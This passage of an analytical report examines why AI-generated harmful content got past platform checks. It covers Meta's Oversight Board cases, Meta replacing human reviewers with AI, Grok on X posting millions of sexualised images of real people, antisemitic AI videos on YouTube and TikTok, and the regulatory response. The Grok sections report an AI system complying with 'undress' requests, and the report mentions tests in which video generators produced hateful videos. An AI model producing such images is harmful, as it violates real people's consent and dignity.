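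A record of a file's origin could partly replace that disclosure. Some AI tools attach one to the files they produce, in a format called C2PA. This guarantee could pass from one component to the next, but it helps only if the next component reads it. Meta told the Board that when the user posted the sexualised deepfake, it was not detecting such records in videos at scale. The Board also cited reports that Meta applied C2PA inconsistently to content from its own AI tools.

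### Videos that Meta's rules forbade

In June 2025 the Oversight Board ruled on a fake advertisement in which the retired Brazilian footballer Ronaldo appeared to promote gambling. The ad had over 600,000 views and 50 reports. In a statement in Engadget's *The Oversight Board says Meta isn't doing enough*, Meta said that it was aggressively enforcing its rules against scams of this kind and testing facial recognition to find them. It also called many of the Board's claims "simply inaccurate".

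The fifty reports suggest that the advertisement was not hard to spot. In its later evidence in the sexualised-video case, Meta said that it enforces its rule against using a famous person's image in a scam "on escalation", meaning after a post reaches a specialist team. If this was already the practice in 2025, an ordinary reviewer could have recognised the fake but had no authority to apply the rule.

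Futurism, a technology news site, found other videos that Meta left up after users reported them. In September 2026 it reported on AI-generated videos of physical child abuse that Meta had at first said met its standards. *Meta Is Refusing to Remove AI-Generated Videos of Coaches* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes Facebook accounts devoted to AI-generated videos of coaches touching young athletes inappropriately. Meta told users that the videos broke no rules, then reversed its decision when Futurism followed up.

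This reversal is good evidence that the first decision was a mistake, because the videos had not changed and Harrison Dupré does not describe any change in the rules. It doesn't show whether software or a person made that decision. It is also unclear how much difference it would have made to check whole accounts instead of single videos. Some clips might pass for ordinary coaching on their own, but an account full of them is much harder to excuse. Other clips showed abuse so plainly that a check on a single video should have stopped them.

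Press attention also helped in Ireland, where a deepfake showed the presidential candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the election. Users shared it nearly 30,000 times on Facebook before Meta removed it. Meta closed the account behind it after the Irish Independent contacted the company. The contrast with the councillor's video suggests that the rules mattered too, since a fake withdrawal interferes with an election in a way that a fake opinion about refugees usually doesn't.

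### Which route was commonest

The table sorts the cases by the most likely reason the harm got past Meta's checks. It uses Meta's interpretation of its own rules because Meta's software and reviewers enforce that interpretation.

| Video | Meta's position | Likeliest route | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexualised deepfake | Allowed for adults | Rule gap | The Board thought an existing rule covered it |
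| Scottish councillor | Allowed | Rule gap | A majority of the Board thought it was hate speech |
| Campaigner | Allowed | Rule gap | The Board found a breach of the bullying policy |
| War video | Allowed without a label | Rule gap | The page behind it broke other rules |
| Ronaldo advertisement | Opposed to such scams | Shared miss | Perhaps only specialists could apply the rule |
| Child abuse | Allowed at first | Shared miss | The reason for the first decision is unclear |
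| Young athletes | Allowed, then reversed | Shared miss | One check may have made the only decision |

Rule gaps are the most common route, accounting for four of the seven cases. That count depends heavily on whose interpretation of the rules is used. If the Board was right about the existing rules, the first three videos were violations that Meta's checks should have stopped, and most of the cases become misses. But the Board also recommended rule changes in all three cases, which suggests it did not think poor enforcement was the only problem.

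The war video is the hardest to classify. The Board agreed that it did not meet the threshold for removal, which requires a risk of imminent physical harm. It wanted a warning label, which Meta's existing policy allowed for. After the Board asked who was behind the page, Meta investigated, disabled three linked accounts for inauthentic behaviour and "engagement abuse", and removed the page and with it the video. A check on the accounts could therefore have stopped the video without anyone judging its content. Meta had activated its crisis procedures and assigned extra resources, but it did not investigate the accounts until the Board asked.

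The three routes also leave out that in most of these cases, a check existed but never ran. In at least three of the cases, no reviewer looked at the video before the Board became involved, so calling these misses would wrongly suggest that a reviewer had misjudged it.

Several of the posts contain combination harm, but in none of the seven cases is it clearly the reason the checks failed. A picture of wrecked buildings could come from a film, but it becomes deceptive when the text calls it live footage from a real city. An otherwise harmless slapstick clip of a woman eating junk food at the gym is harmful when she is a real person whom strangers have been abusing about her appearance. Meta's specialists could consider the whole post in both cases and still decided to leave it up, so a filter that assessed combined meaning perfectly under the same rules would probably have left both posts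 up too.

An earlier classifier might still have missed the harm because it processed the words and the picture separately. Even the detailed decision on the sexualised video includes no classifier scores, so the public record doesn't rule this out.

These cases are also a poor sample of what gets past Meta. The Board says it gives priority to cases that could affect many users, matter to public debate or raise important questions about Meta's policies. The last criterion favours cases that expose gaps in the rules. The Board learns less about policy from a video that plainly breaks a rule and that Meta removes as soon as somebody asks, even if such videos are far more common. Cases can also drop out, as when the Board stopped reviewing an AI-generated video of the Hungarian politician Péter Magyar after the person who posted it deleted it, according to the Oversight Board's *Board to Address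 AI-Generated Video of Politician Posted Before Hungarian Election*.

### Replacing reviewers with AI

Meta has been cutting human moderation jobs and giving more of the work to AI. On 25 November 2026 The Guardian published accounts from employees who called the change a "mess". Harrison Dupré (2026) summarises their complaints in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*. Some teams have half or two-thirds of their former staff, and others no longer exist. The employees said the AI systems struggle with nuance, especially in languages other than English, and often remove posts they should leave up. Users who lose a post this way now find it harder to reach anyone who can restore it.

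Meta rejected the claim that its moderation is dysfunctional. It said it began experimenting with more advanced AI systems earlier in 2026. According to Meta, in its latest tests these systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average "when enforcing against violating content" and found 10% more violations.

The two accounts can both be true. Employees who deal with complaints see mostly the decisions that went wrong, so their experience can't establish an error rate. Meta's average could be accurate even if AI makes worse decisions in less common languages. If people make mistakes at the same rate in every language, and AI makes 20% fewer than people in the languages with 90% of the decisions but 50% more in the rest, AI makes 13% fewer overall. Meta has said that its advanced systems can add capacity in any language and adapt to cultural nuance, but the employees reported nearly the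 opposite. Separate results for each language would do much to settle the disagreement.

Meta also doesn't give the human rates behind its comparisons. If people get 10% of these decisions wrong, 13% fewer mistakes means that AI gets 8.7% wrong. If people get 40% wrong, AI still gets 34.8% wrong. If people find 50 of every 100 violations, an AI that finds 10% more finds 55 and misses 45. It isn't clear whether the 13% covers only wrongful removals or all errors. A lower error rate can also still lead to more mistakes overall, because software can make many more decisions. With twice as many decisions, a 13% lower rate would produce 74% more mistakes.

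The comparison also measures people and software separately, so it doesn't show what happens when Meta removes one of them from the pipeline. If people find 50 of 100 violations, AI finds 55, and their misses are independent, together they would find 77.5 on average. Replacing the people with AI would raise the number only from 50 to 55. Keeping both would help less if they tend to miss the same violations, and reviewing everything twice would be expensive.

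The Board's cases offer one good argument for Meta to use more AI. Nobody reviewed the reports about the councillor, the war video or the sexualised deepfake, and software could at least examine every report. Users uploaded the content in those cases in 2025, before the experiments Meta describes, so the cases are not evidence that the newer systems fail. Futurism's coverage from autumn 2026 is more relevant, but it doesn't establish which system handled the videos.

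Meta also says that people can appeal if they think it made a mistake. Users appealed over the councillor's video and the sexualised deepfake, but no person reviewed either post until the Board intervened. Meta may handle appeals against removals differently, though the employees' accounts suggest that users whose posts are removed also have trouble reaching a person.

Finally, somebody has to decide what counts as a mistake. If Meta scored its systems against its own reading of the rules, leaving up the campaigner's video and the councillor's video would both have counted as correct decisions. Scoring them against the Board's judgement would not remove the difficulty entirely, because its members disagreed about whether the councillor's video was hate speech and, if it wasn't, whether Meta should have removed it, given it a "High Risk AI" label or used the milder "AI Info" label.

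## What failed on X, YouTube and TikTok, and whether chaining was the cause

Meta writes its reviewers' rules and decides how many reviewers to employ and which reports reach them. Some critics think that harm usually gets through because an owner chose not to stop it, and that choices like Meta's explain platform failures better than any theory about combining components.

### The case against the owners

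The strongest example is Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owns the social network X. Grok has an account on X that answers users in public. Around January 2026, that account posted huge numbers of sexualised pictures made from photographs of real people, at other users' request. X's safety team warned that it would punish users who asked for illegal material.

In *Why Musk is Culpable in Grok's Undressing Disaster*, Salvaggio (2026) replies that the company had several chances to prevent each picture. It selects the training data, writes Grok's standing instructions, can rewrite a user's request and can scan the finished image. One published instruction told Grok that the words "teenage" or "girl" in a request did not necessarily mean the person was underage. Software also marked pictures as unsuitable for work and hid them until a user clicked. Where that software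 recognised a sexual picture, the check had worked, and the company had chosen to show a warning instead of blocking the picture.

Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin report in *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users* that, according to former employees, Musk promoted a measure of how many seconds people spent talking to Grok, and xAI relaxed its limits on sexual material to attract users. Safety staff at X repeatedly warned managers that the tools could produce illegal images. For most of 2025, xAI's own safety team had two or three people, compared with dozens at some rivals. A source quoted by the television station KEYT said that at a meeting shortly before the scandal, Musk "was really unhappy" about restrictions on Grok's image generator.

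Much of this comes from unnamed sources, and xAI did not answer the reporters' detailed questions. But if an owner's choices caused the harm, a different choice should reduce it quickly without new technology, and X made such a choice in January.

### Grok on X

xAI added its image-editing tools to X in December 2025. On 31 December Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini, and requests surged. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, report that the account posted more than 4.4 million images between then and 8 January. It had posted 311,762 in the previous nine days.

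The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British campaign group, separately estimated how many of the images were sexualised.

| | New York Times | Center for Countering Digital Hate |
|---|---|---|
| Images examined | 525,000 | 20,000, chosen at random |
| What it counted | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of anyone |
| Share | At least 41% | About 65% |
| Estimated total | 1.8 million | 3 million |

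The Times used two AI models to classify the images and checked some results by hand. The Center's definition included people in underwear or swimwear. Both estimates are based on what the pictures showed, so neither is a count of real people who had not consented.

The Center found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, it applied the sample's rates to 4.6 million images:

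$$\frac{101}{20{,}000}\times 4{,}600{,}000 \approx 23{,}000$$

Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes that Grok produced "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. That overstates the evidence, because 23,000 is a central estimate (sampling error alone makes about 19,000 to 28,000 plausible) and some of the images the Center called sexualised may not be illegal.

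On 8 January X began letting only paying users generate images with Grok's account, and the number of images fell sharply. About a week later it said that nobody could use the account to make pictures of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that the account then largely ignored requests for bikinis, though it still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Much of the harm therefore stopped within two weeks of Musk's post, which supports the critics. X apparently could have imposed the same limits in December.

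The limits did not cover Grok's own app and website. In early February, Reuters reported a test in which nine of its reporters gave Grok clothed photographs of themselves or colleagues. Grok still made sexualised images in private, even after the reporters said the person did not consent (Gairola, 2026, *Elon Musk's Grok Still Generates Nonconsensual Sexualized Images Despite X's Promised Curbs*). In June, Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes still accessible on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026).

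Chaining therefore did not create these images. The generator was unsafe on its own and would have failed an ordinary component test, so the case is not a counterexample to the claim that safe components make a safe pipeline. One person who worked on the generator told Siddiqui and colleagues that it had complied with about 90% of the "undress" requests they saw from spring 2025. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), which covered the app, the website and the X account, rated Grok's overall risk "Unacceptable".

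The connection to X still made the harm worse. Most image generators return a picture to the person who asked for it, who then decides whether to publish it. Grok's account published each picture itself, often where the woman in it and people she knew could find it.

Connecting an image generator to X also undermined one of the platform's existing checks. Siddiqui and colleagues report that X typically found child sexual abuse material by comparing uploads with a database of known illegal images, and a newly edited photograph would not automatically match. The check could have passed every test on known images. In contract terms, its guarantee depended on illegal images being copies of known ones, which was no longer true once the generator could make new ones. Although X and xAI had the same owner, X's safety staff had trouble finding out which xAI team to contact.

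A generator that refused to undress real people would have prevented most of the harm. Checking each picture before publication would have kept many off X, but not out of the app. The owner would have had to choose either change, so the business decision seems the best single explanation for the harm.

Regulators have been slower to reach conclusions. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened a case on 12 January. It also planned to test X and Grok in February and March with accounts it controlled, a kind of end-to-end test (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). As of the October update to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), Ofcom had not found that X broke the law. It did find that some accounts without age verification could reach pornography, but X fixed this, and the problem was not directly related to the reports about Grok.

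The European Commission opened its own case on 26 January (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*) and had not decided it by early December. The EU's €120 million fine against X is a separate matter, in which regulators objected to X's blue checkmarks (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). Canada's privacy commissioner found in June that the Grok deepfakes broke Canadian privacy law (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law*).

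In November, Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI. The states claim that the companies deliberately gave Grok weak safeguards to attract users, according to *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). No court has yet ruled on that claim.

### Antisemitic videos on YouTube and TikTok

On YouTube and TikTok, one company often makes the generator and another runs the platform. The children's videos described earlier, such as the song about riding without seatbelts, were reported without a removal rate. *AI-Generated Antisemitism* (2026), by CyberWell, an Israeli non-profit that campaigns against antisemitism online, gives removal rates for 307 AI-made posts from January 2025 to February 2026. Every post in the sample had got past any safeguards in the generator and stayed on a platform long enough for CyberWell to find it.

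The table gives the post counts implied by CyberWell's percentages. The last column is the removal rate for all the antisemitic posts CyberWell tracked in 2025, as reported by The Jerusalem Post and, for X, by CyberWell.

| Platform | AI-made posts | Removed | Removal rate | All antisemitic posts, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 110 | 97 | 88.2% | 88.8% |
| Facebook and Instagram | 115 | 77 | 67.0% | 57.3% |
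| YouTube | 57 | 16 | 28.1% | 34.2% |
| X | 25 | 5 | 20.0% | 29.5% |

The platforms removed 195 of the 307 AI-made posts, compared with about 190 if each had removed them at its usual rate. Whether a post was removed depended heavily on the platform and, overall, very little on the use of AI. This counts against the idea that adding a generator to the chain defeated moderation that otherwise worked.

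The comparison is rough because more of the AI-made posts were violent, and platforms remove violent posts more often. They might have removed fewer of the AI-made posts if the mix of content had been typical. CyberWell suggests that YouTube and X removed less AI-made content because their rules on it are less explicit. But both also removed less antisemitic content of every kind, which rules on AI content would not explain.

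These rates also don't measure how well automated checks work. CyberWell reports posts to TikTok, Meta and YouTube as a recognised partner, so some removals may have followed its own reports. It has no such role at X, which could partly explain X's low figure. The sample leaves out anything a platform removed before CyberWell found it, and copies of one song make up a significant share of the posts. CyberWell also decided what counted as antisemitic, using a widely adopted but disputed definition and two categories of its own.

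The platforms often removed posts too late. The posts had more than 30 million views in total, and CyberWell found that some violent ones gained hundreds of thousands or millions of views before removal.

Generators with better safeguards would have stopped some of the videos. In 2025 the Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, tried 50 prompts on four video generators, including Google's Veo 3 and OpenAI's Sora 2. The generators produced a hateful video at least 40% of the time, according to the news agency JNS. Hedra, which makes one of the four, said it bans people who try to get around its safeguards.

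A harmful video must get past every filter in a row, but its maker needs only one generator that will produce it, so generators from different companies don't protect a platform the way a row of filters does. If four generators each refused 60% of harmful prompts independently, all four would refuse only about 13% of those prompts (0.6⁴). If they all refused the same prompts, the figure would be 60%, so overlap would help here, although it weakens a row of filters.

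Some of the content was obviously harmful. The AI-generated song "Boom, Boom, Tel Aviv", which celebrates violence against Jews, came from one creator and spread to every major platform. Its lyrics are hateful on their own, so this was closer to several platforms missing the same harmful content than to harm that arises only from a combination. Better links between the platforms would have helped, because one company could have sent the song's fingerprint to the others as soon as it banned the song. CyberWell did something similar by asking the major platforms to remove the song on a large scale.

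The posts that stayed up were more often indirect than those removed. CyberWell's figures imply that platforms removed 87% of the posts that glorified, justified or called for violence (89 of 102), but only 52% of the others (106 of 205). Many of the remaining posts relied on stereotypes, jokes or labels such as "#satire".

A few cases involve combinations. Users made Veo 3 videos from the phrase "promised 3,000 years ago", a joke about Jewish entitlement, and posted them in comment sections to mock victims of antisemitic attacks. The videos were already offensive, but posting them there made them crueller. In a test that the Anti-Defamation League describes on its website, all four generators made a cartoon of a child at a computer who says, "Come and watch people die". The words are disturbing on their own, but a check could recognise them as a possible advertisement only if it had the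 information that a website with a similar name shows videos of mass murders.

A platform can also show videos in a harmful sequence after each has passed moderation. In November 2026 the EU told TikTok to change its feed over a "rabbit hole effect", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). If a feed harms people by showing them many similar videos in a row, removing individual videos is a poor remedy, because each may be acceptable alone.

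Removal rates may depend heavily on the choices of the platforms' owners. TikTok's rate for all antisemitic posts rose from 65.1% in 2024 to 88.8% in 2025, and YouTube's nearly doubled from 17.5%. Differences between the two years' posts may explain some of the increase, but a platform that removed 28% of AI-made posts could probably have removed more with existing technology. TikTok, like YouTube, sells advertising around videos, yet it removed 88%, so the wish for views cannot by itself explain YouTube's lower rate.

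Ofcom agreed targets with X for reviewing reports of illegal hate and terrorist content more quickly. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that X met the targets, but that Ofcom still had concerns about how X handled such content.

### Scam advertisements and Meta's income

The motive is easier to see when a platform earns money directly from the harm. In November 2025 Reuters reported that Meta had projected in internal documents that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. Meta banned advertisers only if its software predicted at least a 95% chance that they were committing fraud. It charged higher rates to suspicious advertisers below that threshold, which was meant to discourage them but also brought in money.

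Meta replied that the documents gave a selective view of its work against fraud. It called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and said it included many legitimate advertisements.

Suppose Meta's software gives 100 advertisers a 90% chance of being fraudulent, and its estimates are accurate. About 90 are fraudsters, but all of them can keep advertising because they fall below the 95% threshold for a ban. A better classifier might rate more of them above 95%. Lowering the threshold to 90% would stop all 90 immediately, but would also ban about 10 honest businesses. The software's estimates are already useful, and Meta decides how many honest customers and how much income to risk by acting on them.

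A provisional EU finding on 3 December 2026 partly supports this account. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), the European Commission accuses Meta of doing too little about millions of scam advertisements, some of which use AI to impersonate public figures. The Commission says the risk remained largely unchanged across Meta's first four annual assessments and that users lacked adequate tools for reporting the advertisements. Meta can still contest the findings, which concern its precautions and do not establish that it tolerated fraud for profit.

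A scam usually begins with an advertisement on Facebook or Instagram and continues on another website, where the victim enters payment details. The Commission suggests that Meta and banks exchange warnings, which could also help by combining evidence that neither has alone. But a company has less reason to exchange warnings if it would lose income from the advertisements it stopped as a result.

Incentives explain well why a company might leave a known fault unfixed, as X did until January, but they explain less about a pipeline that nobody controls. In the window-cleaner example, the companies that make the text and image models gain nothing from the dangerous scene and may never find out about it. Even with better motives, neither company would have access to the other's output.

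### Who answers for the result

Laws can forbid an outcome regardless of which component produced it. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-made ones, within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown or someone authorised to act for them. Platforms must comply even if they can prove that their classifier passed a test.

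This duty begins only after an image has been published and somebody asks for its removal. At the rate the Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated, Grok would have produced more than half a million further sexualised images in the 48 hours allowed for removing one. Many of the bikini pictures would probably fall outside the law, because its definition generally requires nudity or sexual conduct.

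The EU's ban on AI "nudification" tools, which has applied since 2 December 2026, acts earlier in the chain by targeting the tools. It defines a banned tool by what it produces, so it doesn't depend on a victim finding the picture. Vergnolle questions whether new bans are the best answer when the EU could enforce its existing rules more vigorously.

Other rules apply to a single company's model or service. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce the serious risks their models pose. Such a rule can cover an image generator that readily undresses people in photos, but it is less likely to cover a harmless picture that becomes dangerous when paired with a script from another company's model.

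Regulating services by type can also leave a gap where two services meet. In a February statement, Ofcom (2026) said that Britain's Online Safety Act covers images users share with each other, but generally not images a chatbot makes in a private conversation, unless they are pornographic. Ofcom could therefore investigate the spread of Grok's pictures on X, but not the creation of illegal images by the separate Grok service. British law made it a crime from 6 February to create or request such intimate images, so users are responsible as well.

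The EU's Digital Services Act comes closer to a rule about how components are connected. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *X faces probe over Grok roll-out in EU*, the Commission is investigating whether X assessed the risks of adding Grok's functions before it deployed them. Such an assessment could have revealed that matching known images would not catch new ones. But the platform writes the assessment and decides what to include. Vergnolle found that X did not mention Grok as a risk in any of its three annual reports, and that in one it classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that Grok was part of X's service or a related system and that the reports should have covered it.

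Enforcement is slow even when the law covers the harm. In October 2026, nine months after opening its case against X, Ofcom suggested in a letter that Parliament consider a new power to make companies act in urgent cases before an investigation ends (Griffiths, 2026, *Online Safety Act*).

Responsibility for Grok's pictures on X is fairly easy to assign, because one group of companies made the generator, connected it to the platform and published the results. American law may still complicate this, because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects platforms from many claims over what their users publish, and Salvaggio notes that its application to AI-generated material is unsettled.

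The window-cleaner video is a harder case. Suppose the text company, the image company and the platform all followed the rules. Neither the American removal duty nor the European ban applies, because nothing in the video is sexual. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to reduce systemic risks to children, but one dangerous video would hardly prove that a platform had failed to.

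The maker of the video is then the obvious person to hold responsible, because only the maker chose the components and had both the script and the picture before publication. Holding makers responsible would give people who join components a reason to test the result, even if every supplier had provided a certificate. It would do little against an anonymous account that publishes 50 videos a day and reappears under another name when the platform closes it. There, a regulator may have to turn to the platform, which can at least limit how many children's videos an unidentified account may publish.
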